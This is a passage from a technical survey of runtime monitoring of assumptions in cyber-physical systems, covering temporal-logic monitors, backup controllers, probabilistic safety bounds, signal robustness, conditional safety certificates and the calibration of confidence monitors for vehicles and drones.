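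A requirement that combines the two forms may never get a definite verdict. An example is "whenever the heater is switched on, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees". A monitor can never report that this is false, because the water could still warm up later, or that it is true, because a later attempt could fail. If "eventually" is replaced with a deadline such as "within 7 steps", the monitor can report a violation once the deadline passes without the water reaching 100 degrees.

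A model of the system also helps, because it rules out some continuations. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta model a heater in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*. The temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, to a maximum of 100, and falls by 10 to 20 while it is off, to a minimum of 0. A fault switches the heater off for good. The monitor receives only the temperature and the switch-on command.

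Suppose the temperature is 0 when the first command arrives, then 20, then 10. The rise shows that the heater was on, and the drop shows that it has turned off. In the model, only the permanent fault can turn the heater off once it is on, so the water will never reach 100 degrees. The monitor reports "false" after three observations, whereas a monitor without the model would stay inconclusive forever. With the deadline of 7 steps, if the water is still below 40 degrees after 4 steps, it would have to gain more than 60 degrees in the remaining 3. The model rules this out, so the monitor reports the violation 3 steps early.

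These conclusions are only as good as the model, so the method adds a fourth verdict for the case where the model itself is wrong. Let L(u) be the set of all runs of the model that agree with the observations u. The verdict is

- *out of model* if L(u) is empty,
- *true* if L(u) is not empty and all its runs satisfy the requirement,
- *false* if L(u) is not empty and all its runs violate it,
- *inconclusive* in every other case.

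If the temperature jumped from 20 to 60 degrees in one step, no run of the model would fit and the verdict would permanently be "out of model". An operator can then tell a failed requirement from a failed assumption. A broken heater needs repair, while an impossible temperature means nobody should trust the monitor's other verdicts. However, the monitor can detect a wrong model only if the observations contradict it.

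The monitor computes the verdict by tracking every state the system could be in. After each observation, it determines which states could follow and discards those inconsistent with the observation. It then uses a model checker, a program that searches all behaviours of a model, to check whether any remaining run satisfies the requirement and whether any violates it.

All this happens during operation, and it is slow compared with evaluating a ModelPlex formula. The fastest version took 0.9 seconds to check two requirements on the three heater observations, or about 0.15 seconds per requirement and observation. That would take up most of the small robot's control cycle, and most missions have much more complex requirements. On a set of 55 common requirement patterns, this version was on average about ten times as fast as the next best. Cimatti and colleagues suggest using the method for planetary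 explorers, where observations arrive rarely and much of the system's state is hidden.

### Writing monitors as streams

Logical formulas become awkward when an assumption involves averages, filtered signals or geometry. Stream languages such as Lola suit these better. Sensor readings enter as input streams, and each output stream has an equation that defines it from the others. For example, a monitor can count how long an aircraft has been above its permitted 200 metres:

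count(n) = 0 if altitude(n) ≤ 200, otherwise count(n − 1) + 1

A single bad reading then doesn't trigger an alarm set at count > 10. Since each equation refers back a fixed number of steps, the tool can calculate before the flight how much memory the monitor will need.

In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues use a version of Lola to check assumptions during drone missions. A planner computes a flight strategy that is guaranteed to succeed, but only on a simplified map made up of separate zones. The guarantee applies only when the assumptions hold, so a mission can fail without violating it. For example, the drone may report that it has photographed every zone when one picture missed its target. Gorostiaga and colleagues call this a *silent mission failure*.

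On a search mission, the planner assumes that a photograph taken in a zone covers the whole zone. The monitor has no access to the picture's content, so it checks a stricter condition, that the drone stays close to its target and tilts by less than about 3 degrees throughout the exposure. It can therefore raise an alarm even when the picture covers the whole zone. The monitor also checks whether the drone has entered a no-fly zone and, if so, how far. That distance gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict and helps whoever analyses the flight judge how serious the violation was. Post-flight analysis of real flights with a small quadcopter used a constant 13.4 megabytes of memory.

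During a patrol, a second monitor repeatedly simulates the rest of the flight with a simple model of the aircraft and a copy of its guidance software. If it predicts the aircraft will pass too far from the centre of a target zone, the controller tries again. If it predicts a complete miss, the controller skips that location, and if it predicts a large drift, the aircraft aborts the mission. In a simulated flight with steadily increasing wind, the predicted error on one leg rose above 100 metres. The system computed new routes until one led to the target, and later, when the wind became too strong, sent the aircraft home. The predictions rely on a new assumption, that the simple aircraft model is accurate enough, so the monitor keeps adjusting one of the model's parameters to fit the measured motion.

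### Proving the monitor's specification correct

The tools can guarantee that a monitor computes exactly what its specification says, but engineers can get the specification wrong. Such mistakes matter most when the monitor triggers emergency actions. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, describes an uncrewed aircraft with three such actions: it brakes if take-off goes wrong, opens a parachute if it leaves its permitted area in flight, and climbs for another attempt if a landing goes wrong. Triggering two of these at once could be disastrous, for example if the parachute opens during a landing approach.

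Their extension of Lola lets engineers write specifications with *assume* lines, which give conditions on the monitor's inputs, and *assert* lines, which give properties its outputs must have. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the assertions follow from the assumptions at every step, for flights of any length. It uses induction and treats the beginning and end of a stream separately, because equations that look back or ahead must use default values there.

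In a simplified version of the aircraft monitor, the conditions are roughly these:

| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Brake | Altitude below 1 m, speed too low, too far along the runway |
| Parachute | Outside the permitted area, altitude above 100 m |
| Climb | Landing, altitude at least 10 m, too fast or landing gear not ready |

Braking cannot coincide with the parachute or the climb, because it happens at different altitudes. The parachute and the climb can coincide above 100 metres, so the proof fails until the engineer adds the assumption that the aircraft never lands outside its permitted area. The operating plan justifies this assumption, but a real aircraft could violate it, so Baumeister and colleagues added a way to monitor such assumptions during flight.

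When tested on specifications based on interviews with aviation experts, the extension exposed safety-critical errors, from wrong default values to faulty algorithms that produced unexpected patterns over time.

Errors can also arise between the specification and the running code. *From Timed Automata to Go* generates code from timing models that engineers have verified with the tool UPPAAL, and adds runtime monitors. The approach is meant for systems where the new code must work with older, unverified software.

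### Handing over to a backup controller

A verdict improves safety only if the system responds to it. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a monitor watches it, and a backup controller takes over if a check fails. A standard for uncrewed aircraft proposes a similar design. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers can use ModelPlex monitors in the same way, but these monitors come with a proof and check the whole model as well as the controller's commands.

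The backup has to take over while it can still prevent an accident. A proof of this uses an invariant J, a set of safe states that the verified system never leaves once it is inside. For two cars in a lane, J roughly requires that the rear car could brake to a halt before reaching the point where the front car would stop. Engineers then have to prove that in every state in J the backup chooses commands that the model permits, and that the monitor blocks any command from the main controller that could take the machine out of J before the next check.

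The second condition depends on how far reality can differ from the model. ModelPlex handles this with a *prediction monitor*, which accepts a command only if the machine stays in J for the next ε seconds under every disturbance up to a stated size δ. In the water tank, with a capacity of 1, a level of 0.8 and 2 seconds between decisions, the ideal model allows an inflow of up to (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. If an unexpected inflow of up to 0.05 is possible, the prediction monitor allows only 0.05. Without a limit on the disturbance, no controller could guarantee safety between two measurements.

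The guarantee after a switch depends on which check failed. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup can replace it before it takes effect, and Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper proves that the machine then stays in J. When a check on the physical world fails, the deviation has already happened. The corresponding theorem guarantees safety if the backup had taken over when the deviation began, but a real backup can only start from the state the machine has reached by the time the monitor detects the deviation.

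The backup's safety proof also relies on the model of the machine's motion, so the proof no longer applies once the monitor finds that the machine is not moving as the model predicts. Bohrer and colleagues therefore use a verified backup only when their robot's controller issues a bad command. The backup replaces the command and the mission continues. When the physical check fails, the program leaves the control loop, reports the violation and passes control to recovery software, which tries to bring the robot to safety but is not guaranteed to succeed.

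## What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

When the physical check on the small wheeled robot fails, its program exits the control loop, whether the distance reading was too short by a millimetre or by several centimetres. The safety theorem behind the check does not distinguish between these cases. Li and colleagues define assumptions and guarantees as statements that are either true or false, so the relation A ⇒ G gives the operator a guarantee when the assumptions hold and no conclusion about safety when they fail.

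### Three kinds of lost information

A verdict on A does not show how badly an assumption fails. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it either moves 0.01 units forwards or slips back by the same distance. The proof assumes that it slips with probability 1/4, so on average it gets 0.005 units closer per step and is certain to arrive eventually. In reality the robot has to cross a slope, and at the steepest point the probability of slipping is 1/4 + a. Any a above zero violates the assumption, so a correct monitor gives the same verdict whether a is 0.01 or 0.75. With a = 0.01, the robot slips at most 26% of the time and is still certain to arrive, but with a = 0.75 it slips every time at the steepest point and never gets past it.

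When an assumption concerns a quantity that the machine cannot observe, a careful monitor may have to answer "undecided", though better reasoning can sometimes avoid this. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) gives the example of a monitor that checks that a processor's last three load readings add up to at most 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. If the monitor updates its total using ranges, adding the newest reading and subtracting the oldest, it gets a total between 12 and 20 and cannot decide. If it keeps the missing reading as a variable x, the total is (x + 4 + 5) + 7 − x = 16, which violates the limit.

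This works only when the unknown cancels out. If the readings after the missing one had been 4 and 7, the total of the three would be x + 11, which lies between 12 and 16, so we could not tell by algebra whether it exceeds 15. But if all values of x between 1 and 5 are equally likely, the total is within the limit with probability 3/4. A verdict of "undecided" leaves out this probability, although calculating it requires a new assumption about how x is distributed.

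Finally, a proof usually needs several assumptions to hold at once, so the verdict is "no" if any one of them fails. If six assumptions each hold 98% of the time and fail independently, all six hold together only 89% of the time. With twenty such assumptions, the figure is 67%. A single "no" for the whole set could mean that one assumption failed briefly or that most of them failed.

### From the assumptions to the probability of safety

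Let p be the probability that the assumptions hold, given the observations so far, and let s be the probability that the machine is safe if they fail. The machine is either in a situation where the assumptions hold or in one where they do not, so

Pr(safe) = Pr(A) · Pr(safe | A) + Pr(not A) · Pr(safe | not A)

With an absolute guarantee, Pr(safe | A) = 1, and therefore

Pr(safe) = p + s(1 − p)

If p = 0.9 and s = 0.06, the rate measured for the underwater vehicle, the probability of safety is 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.906. If s is 0.95 instead, the probability rises to 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.995. Two systems with the same confidence in their assumptions can therefore have risks of 9.4% and 0.5%.

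Since s(1 − p) cannot be negative, p is a lower bound on the probability of safety even if s is unknown. How close p is to that probability depends on s. For the underwater vehicle, the two are nearly equal. For a system with s = 0.95, an operator who treated 1 − p as the risk would overestimate it by a factor of 20.

The value of s also determines whether a drop in confidence is a useful warning. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability of safety falls from 0.906 to 0.53 when s = 0.06, but only from 0.995 to 0.975 when s = 0.95. The bound s ≤ e₁ + e₂ given earlier puts a ceiling on the probability of safety:

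p ≤ Pr(safe) ≤ p + (e₁ + e₂)(1 − p)

Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if a monitor never overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by more than e, it never overstates the probability of safety by more than e either, whatever s is. Their bound on the average error in both directions also requires e₁ and e₂, because the monitor might greatly understate the safety of a machine that often stays safe when the assumptions are violated.

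The two verdicts correspond to p = 1 and p = 0 in the formula. If A is certainly true, p = 1 and the machine is safe. If A is certainly false, p = 0 and the probability of safety is s, which the proof does not provide. Estimating p helps when the operator is unsure whether the assumptions hold, but it does not measure how serious a violation is. Severity affects s, which is an average over slight and gross violations. For the robot on the slope, s is 1 when a = 0.01 and 0 when a = 0.75.

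### Guarantees that are themselves probabilistic

Some proofs establish only that the machine is safe with probability at least 1 − b when the assumptions hold. The first term of the sum is then at least p(1 − b), and dropping the other term gives

Pr(safe) ≥ p(1 − b)

With p = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the bound is 0.855. The guarantee and the check of its assumptions can each be probabilistic or not, so there are four combinations:

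| | Yes-or-no check | Probabilistic check |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute guarantee** | ModelPlex: safe if the checks pass, otherwise no conclusion | Ruchkin and colleagues: safe with probability at least p |
| **Probabilistic guarantee** | Giacobbe and colleagues: safe with probability at least 1 − b if the assumptions hold, no conclusion after an alarm | Peper and colleagues: safe with probability at least p(1 − b) |

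When a probabilistic guarantee relies on a yes-or-no check, its number b comes from the proof and stays the same throughout the mission. The guarantee is therefore not a graded assessment, though the number makes it easy to mistake for one. If the proof gives a 99% chance of safety, the operator can quote 99% until the check fails, and no figure afterwards.

Giacobbe and colleagues study this combination. Their guarantees use a *supermartingale certificate*, a function of the state whose expected value must fall by a stated amount at each step. For the robot on the slope, the function is its distance from the target. The model allows slips, so a single slip is no evidence against the assumption. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth at each step. A slip multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.75λ,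 and a step forwards multiplies it by 1 − 0.25λ. If the robot slips with probability 1/4, as the proof assumes, the wealth does not grow on average.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. Ville's inequality ensures that, if the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however long the mission lasts. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, the alarm threshold is 20, and six slips in a row from the start would trigger an alarm.

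The monitor's output is still 0 or 1, so a wealth of 19 and a wealth of 1 both produce the verdict "no alarm", though 19 is much stronger evidence against the assumption. The bound δ also covers only false alarms. Giacobbe and colleagues test experimentally how well the monitor detects real violations, but they do not prove a limit on how many it misses. So the absence of an alarm does not give a value for p.

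Peper and colleagues make both parts probabilistic. They build a model of a vision-based system in which each perception error has a range of possible probabilities, and calculate a minimum probability of safety, 1 − b, that applies to every model within those ranges. They then record data in a new environment and use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability, p, that the error probabilities there fall within the ranges. A conventional hypothesis test would only have rejected the model or failed to reject it.

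In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. The verified probability of success was at least 0.58. On four sets of data from an unchanged environment, p was between 0.65 and 0.78. Multiplying p by 0.58 gives a lower bound on success of between 0.38 and 0.45. The agent succeeded every time, so the bound was very cautious. Wider ranges would make the model more likely to cover the new environment, but they would also lower the verified probability of success.

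The product is also not a strict bound here, because the reported p is a median over the model's states, and up to half of them could have a lower value. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the minimum is very sensitive to states with little data. They calculated p from recorded trajectories before deployment, so this experiment did not test a monitor running during a mission.

They shifted the agent's estimates of the waypoint in ten further environments. The value of p was 0.0000 in all ten, while the agent's success rate ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%. The method correctly detected that the model no longer applied, but its output did not distinguish an agent that succeeded half the time from one that almost always failed.

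### Measuring the distance to a violation

Engineers can grade violations without using probabilities. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for requirements on measured quantities over time, such as "the distance stays above 10 metres for the next 30 seconds". Besides a true-or-false value, each formula has a number called its *robustness*, written ρ. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the usual rules for a measured value v and a threshold c:

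- ρ(v ≥ c) = v − c
- ρ(v ≤ c) = c − v
- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ and ψ) = min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))
- ρ(φ or ψ) = max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))

*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" and "eventually" as "and" and "or" along the time axis, so "always" takes the smallest value over the period and "eventually" takes the largest. A theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive result means the signal satisfies the requirement and a negative result means the signal violates it. A result of exactly zero does not settle which is the case. The size of the number is roughly how far the signal could change before the verdict flips, according to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020).

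Suppose the underwater vehicle, which must stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, measures distances of 14, 12 and 11 metres. The margins to the nearer limit are 4, 2 and 1 metres, so the robustness is 1. A last reading of 9.5 metres would make the robustness −0.5, and one of 2 metres would make it −8. An engineer can apply the same rules to the assumption that perception errors stay below 2 metres. An error of 2.1 metres then gives a robustness of −0.1, and one of 20 metres gives −18.

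The robustness score of a conjunction is the lowest score among its parts, so six assumptions that all fail slightly can get the same score as one slight failure and five comfortable passes. The parts may also have different units, such as metres and degrees, so the score depends on how the engineer scales them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that researchers have defined several robustness measures with different properties, including some that replace the minimum and maximum with other functions.

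The same margin can also correspond to different probabilities that the vehicle is within the limit. Suppose the vehicle must stay more than 10 metres away and measures a distance of 11 metres, with a measurement error that follows a normal distribution centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the true distance is above 10 metres with a probability of about 98%. If it is 2 metres, the probability is about 69%. The robustness is 1 in both cases. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues criticise monitors with fixed safety margins for this reason, since they do not adapt to noisy or missing inputs. Robustness therefore shows how severe a violation is, but only for quantities that the machine can measure well.

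### Weaker guarantees under weaker conditions

Another option is to prepare several guarantees in advance, so that if an assumption fails, the operator loses only the strongest one. *Conditional Safety Certificates*, or ConSerts, work this way. They are part of a research programme on dynamic risk management at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) explain that the aim is to improve performance by letting machines respond to their current abilities and situation instead of always relying on worst-case assumptions.

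A ConSert lists the guarantees a system can offer and links each one to its conditions. Some conditions are *runtime evidence*, which the system collects itself, for example from a sensor. Others are *demands*, which another system's guarantees must fulfil. A tree of "and" and "or" gates determines which guarantees currently apply. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to the method, a robot picks parts from boxes on a workbench it shares with a person. The engineers prepare several guarantees about the robot's speed, all with the same supporting argument but different permitted ranges.

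Suppose the robot may move at up to 1 m/s if a scanner guarantees that nobody is within 2 metres, and at up to 0.25 m/s if it guarantees that nobody is within half a metre. When a person is 1 metre away, only the condition for the lower speed holds, so the robot slows down. A system with only the 2-metre guarantee would have to stop.

The single implication A ⇒ G becomes a series A₁ ⇒ G₁, A₂ ⇒ G₂ and so on, with progressively weaker conditions and guarantees. Each step is still all-or-nothing, so the system treats a person at 0.49 metres differently from one at 0.51 metres. The monitor smooths out isolated errors by taking a majority vote over recent samples, but it does not report how reliable the scanner is. An engineer could add that information by estimating a probability for each condition. Each guarantee is at least as probable as its condition, or Pr(Gᵢ) ≥ Pr(Aᵢ). An operator might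 then learn that the conditions for the higher speed hold with probability 0.9 and those for the lower speed with probability 0.999.

The extra guarantees require work at design time. According to *WAP* (2021), a paper on machine-readable safety documents, safety experts or independent bodies should issue a ConSert only after a strict manual check of the whole argument, including evidence for every guarantee. The method also helps only with violations the engineers foresaw. If no prepared set of conditions holds, the system again has no guarantee.

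### The case for yes-or-no checks

Yes-or-no checks are simple enough for a person to review in full. The code that Fraunhofer IESE generates from a ConSert has about 150 fixed lines plus roughly 10 for each element, and the institute measured its speed on a small board with a 64 MHz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory. Schneider and colleagues suggest surrounding a learned component with several supervisors. A simple, conventionally built supervisor can be the last layer of defence, and the safety argument then depends mainly on it, though ideally the others work well enough that it never has to act.

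A yes-or-no check can also come with a proof about each individual run, as in ModelPlex, and that proof does not depend on how often similar situations ended well. A probability of 0.99 does not exclude an accident on this run, and it may be wrong if conditions have changed since engineers collected the data. *Science of Safe AI* notes that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and that they depend on assumptions about the input distribution that may not hold in practice.

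But the same report warns that worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for complex systems and depend on assumptions about the environment. Some participants worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every doubtful detection puts the cars behind it at risk.

Such checks need no data only when engineers already have reliable limits, for example from physics. For learned perception, engineers have to estimate the error bound from data, and there may be no useful bound that always holds. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and an engineer sets the bound at three standard deviations. An error then exceeds the bound in 0.27% of readings. With five readings per second and independent errors, this happens about once every 74 seconds. The check is still exact arithmetic, but a "yes"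 is guaranteed to be correct only when the error is within the bound, and the check does not report how likely that is.

Engineers can measure how often a yes-or-no monitor is wrong. Suppose an assumption holds 90% of the time, and the monitor outputs "yes" in 95% of the cases where it holds and 20% of the cases where it fails. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the assumption holds is about 98% after a "yes" and 36% after a "no". A monitor that reports these probabilities is a probabilistic monitor with two outputs, and it needs data just as other probabilistic monitors do. However, it still assigns the same 98% to a borderline "yes" as to a clear one.

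A yes-or-no check is therefore still better when the machine can measure the relevant quantity directly, the error has a firm limit and a false alarm does little harm. The small robot's distance rule nearly meets these conditions, since an unnecessary stop only delays the robot. Assumptions about learned perception rarely meet them, and a probability is more informative there if suitable data exist. A system can also use both. After finding that some of their monitors were overconfident at the highest confidence levels, Ruchkin and colleagues suggested using confidence as an early warning and not as the final word on safety. A simpler check could then make the final decision.

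## Estimating the probability that one assumption holds

A confidence monitor for an assumption A takes the observations so far and outputs a number m between 0 and 1, its estimate of P(A | o₁, …, oₙ). How engineers build one depends on what the assumption is about. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest estimating hidden physical quantities from sensor readings, testing the dynamics model statistically, and using the confidence scores that many perception networks already produce. In later experiments, they gave each system two monitors. One estimates whether the system is in the region that passed verification, and the other estimates whether its motion and measurements match the model.

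### Particles inside the verified region

To estimate whether the underwater vehicle's distance p and heading θ lie in the verified boxes, Ruchkin and colleagues use a *particle filter*. Each particle is a guess (p, θ) at the true state, and it carries a weight. After every new reading, a typical filter goes through these steps:

1. Move each particle as the dynamics model predicts for the latest command, usually with a little random variation.
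2. Calculate the sensor readings that the vehicle would get if the particle were its true state.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the actual readings in that state, then rescale all weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Add up the weights of the particles inside the verified boxes. The sum is the confidence.

Suppose three particles have equal weights and predict ranges of 15, 16 and 17 metres. The sonar reads 15 metres, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 metre. The probabilities of this reading under the three particles are in the ratio 1 : 0.61 : 0.14, so the new weights are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If only the second and third particles lie in verified boxes, the confidence is 0.35 + 0.08 = 0.43. A yes-or-no monitor that used only the most likely particle would output "no".

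The filter moves its particles with the same dynamics model that the proof relies on. If a fin sticks, the particles turn more sharply than the vehicle, and the confidence may be wrong until later readings correct it. The position paper criticises other monitors for relying on the models they should help to validate. This filter has the same weakness, which is one reason to monitor the dynamics separately.

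### Weighting possible starting conditions

For the hill-climbing car, the unknowns are the starting position p₀ and the noise parameters k₁ and k₂. At position p and velocity v, the sensors report

- estimated position = p + k₁v
- estimated velocity = v + k₂p

where k₁ lies between −1 and 1, and k₂ between −0.01 and 0.02. These three unknowns stay the same for the whole run, so the monitor does not have to move its guesses. Before the run, it draws many triples (p₀, k₁, k₂) at random. It then uses the model to calculate what the sensors would report for each triple, and reduces a triple's weight when the actual readings differ. The confidence is the share of the total weight that belongs to triples inside the verified boxes. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a probability from random samples.

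Every reading adds evidence about the same three numbers, so the confidence should settle as the run goes on. How fast it settles depends on how the car moves. Because k₁ multiplies the velocity, it has no effect on the readings while the car stands still and little effect at low speed.

### Testing whether the model fits recent observations

To monitor the dynamics, Ruchkin and colleagues use a tool that Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021), in *ModelGuard*, describe. It takes a short record of commands u and measured outputs y. The model predicts the outputs G(x, u), where x stands for everything unknown, such as hidden states or physical parameters. The record is *consistent* with the model if some permitted x satisfies

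‖G(x, u) − y‖ ≤ ε

where the bars stand for the largest deviation among all the outputs and ε is the acceptable error. ModelPlex asks a similar question, but it needs the model as a set of equations. ModelGuard only needs to run the model, which can be a neural network.

The tool tries values of x at random. If one of them fits, the record is certainly consistent and the search ends. If it does not fit, the tool can also rule out its neighbours, provided the model has a known *Lipschitz constant* L. This means that changing x by an amount r changes no output by more than L·r. If the largest deviation at x is D, then no value closer to x than

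(D − ε)/L

can fit either. For example, let x be a single number between 0 and 1, with L = 2 and ε = 0.1. If x = 0.5 gives a deviation of 0.5, the radius is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2, and one trial rules out everything between 0.3 and 0.7.

As ModelGuard searches, it rules out a growing share γ of the parameter space. Calculating γ exactly would take too long because the neighbourhoods overlap, so ModelGuard calculates a lower bound instead. The user chooses δ, the maximum probability that this bound exceeds the true share.

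Carpenter and colleagues tested the tool on 36 records from an underwater vehicle simulator, half of them with a damaged fin. The tool classified 21 records as consistent with the model, so these included at least 3 of the 18 with a damaged fin. Presumably a damaged fin makes little difference while the vehicle travels almost straight. In the inconsistent records, the tool ruled out more than 80% of the parameter space on average. With real laser scans from a small racing car, it ruled out only about 60% on average.

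A single trial takes a few microseconds, but ruling out most of the space takes too many trials to do during operation. Finding a fit took less than half a second, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a system could treat a record as suspect if it doesn't find a fit quickly. They illustrate this with four runs of the racing car, two of which ended in a crash. An alarm that triggers when more than two thirds of the last second looks inconsistent would have come 3 seconds before the crash. Four runs are too few to estimate how often such an alarm would be false.

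γ measures confidence that the model does not fit, so it is not the probability that the assumption holds. Ruchkin and colleagues write that their monitor outputs 1 if the model fits, and otherwise the share of the parameter space found to be inconsistent. Taken literally, this means a model almost completely ruled out by the data would get nearly the same confidence as one that fits. They presumably mean the monitor to output 1 − γ when the model does not fit.

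The value 1 − γ is the share of the space still to be searched. It is not a probability, because it doesn't account for how likely a fit is in the unsearched part. An output of 1 doesn't prove that the assumption holds, since a vehicle with a damaged fin can produce a record that fits. To find out how reliable these outputs are, engineers have to compare them with cases where they know whether the assumption held.

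### Three calibration errors

Let M be the monitor's output, which varies from case to case. Ruchkin and colleagues measure its calibration in three ways:

- *Expected calibration error*, the average gap between the output and the true probability: E[ |P(A | M) − M| ]
- *Maximum calibration error*, the largest gap at any output m: max |P(A | M = m) − m|
- *Conservative calibration error*, the largest overstatement at any output m: max [m − P(A | M = m)]

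They introduced the third measure, conservative calibration error, because understating and overstating the probability have different consequences. Understating it may cause a false alarm, while overstating it may cause the operator to miss a danger. If the conservative calibration error is zero or less, the monitor is conservative, meaning it never overstates the probability.

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 in 60 cases, and the assumption is true in 48 of them. In another 40 cases it outputs 0.3, and the assumption is true in 20. The true shares are 48/60 = 0.8 and 20/40 = 0.5, so the monitor overstates the probability by 0.1 in the first group and understates it by 0.2 in the second. The errors are

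- expected: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14
- maximum: 0.2
- conservative: 0.1

Real monitors rarely output the same number twice, so Ruchkin and colleagues sort the outputs into ten equal intervals, or bins, from 0 to 1. In each bin they compare the average output with the share of cases where the assumption held. Overstatements and understatements within a bin can cancel out, and bins with few cases give unreliable shares. Even with 60 cases, a share of 0.8 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.1, so the monitor in the example might not be overconfident. The maximum and conservative errors are especially sensitive to this sampling error because each depends on a single bin.

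### Correcting the outputs

Engineers can often reduce these errors without changing the monitor itself. Ruchkin and colleagues use *Platt scaling*, which turns an output m into its log-odds and then into a corrected output m′:

LO(m) = ln(m / (1 − m))

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · LO(m) + d))

With c = −1 and d = 0, the output stays the same. In the example above, c = −0.46 and d = −0.39 turn 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.5, which removes all three errors. Platt scaling has only two parameters, so for some monitors it cannot remove all the errors.

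To find c and d, engineers need a set of outputs mⱼ with known outcomes aⱼ, where aⱼ is 1 if the assumption held and 0 if it failed. They choose the values that minimise

−Σⱼ [ (1 − λ) aⱼ ln m′ⱼ + λ (1 − aⱼ) ln(1 − m′ⱼ) ]

The second term penalizes high confidence in assumptions that failed, and λ sets its weight. Ordinary Platt scaling uses λ = 0.5. Raising λ to 0.8 penalizes overconfidence four times as heavily as underconfidence. In the example, this divides the odds by four, so a true share of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) gives an output of 0.5, and a true share of 0.5 gives 0.2. The conservative error is now −0.3, so the monitor is safely pessimistic, but the expected error has risen from 0 to 0.3.

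Ruchkin and colleagues report that ModelGuard was hard to calibrate because it tends to give extreme values. Platt scaling uses the log-odds of the monitor's output, and the log-odds of 1 are infinite, so an output of exactly 1 stays at 1 unless the engineer first caps it slightly lower.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The assumption was true in 68 of the example's 100 cases. A monitor that always outputs 0.68 has no calibration error of any kind on these cases, but it is useless because its output is the same in dangerous moments as in safe ones.

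Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing any set of predictions with their average never increases the error, on every sample and under all the calibration measures known before their work. They also show that the expected calibration error can be high even when a forecaster reports the true probabilities exactly. If those probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3, each prediction occurs only once, so the observed share for it is either 0 or 1 and the measured error is at least 1/3. Always predicting 0.5 gives an error close to zero. Grouping predictions into bins reduces this problem but does not remove it. Hartline and colleagues construct a new measure under which no predictions have a lower average error than the true probabilities. But it still measures only calibration, so a constant prediction at the right average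 also gets an error near zero on a large sample.

Reporting accuracy alongside calibration error does not always expose the trick. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that a classifier can minimize its calibration error without changing its accuracy by keeping its answers and replacing its confidence with a constant.

Ruchkin and colleagues therefore add two other measures. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between output and outcome:

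(1/N) Σⱼ (mⱼ − aⱼ)²

Lower is better, and on average the true probabilities give the lowest score. The second measure uses the *ROC curve*. To draw it, engineers turn the confidence into a yes-or-no verdict with a threshold, vary the threshold from 0 to 1, and plot the share of true cases that get a "yes" against the share of false cases that do. The *area under the ROC curve* equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. For the example, the numbers are:

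| Outputs | Expected calibration error | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.218 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.68 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| After Platt scaling (0.8 and 0.5) | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 |

The original monitor's Brier score is no better than that of the constant prediction, because its miscalibration cancels out the benefit of its better ranking. Platt scaling corrects the probabilities but does not change the ranking, so it cannot fix a monitor that ranks cases badly.

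Ruchkin and colleagues measured their four monitors in the same way, averaging over 20 random splits of the data into halves for calibration and testing:

| Monitor | Expected error | Conservative error | Conservative error with λ = 0.8 | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, verified region (Monte Carlo) | 0.021 | 0.152 | −0.002 | 0.043 | 0.987 |
| Car, dynamics (ModelGuard) | 0.157 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.764 |
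| Underwater vehicle, verified region (particle filter) | 0.100 | 0.260 | −0.039 | 0.176 | 0.829 |
| Underwater vehicle, dynamics (ModelGuard) | 0.197 | 0.296 | 0.099 | 0.224 | 0.676 |

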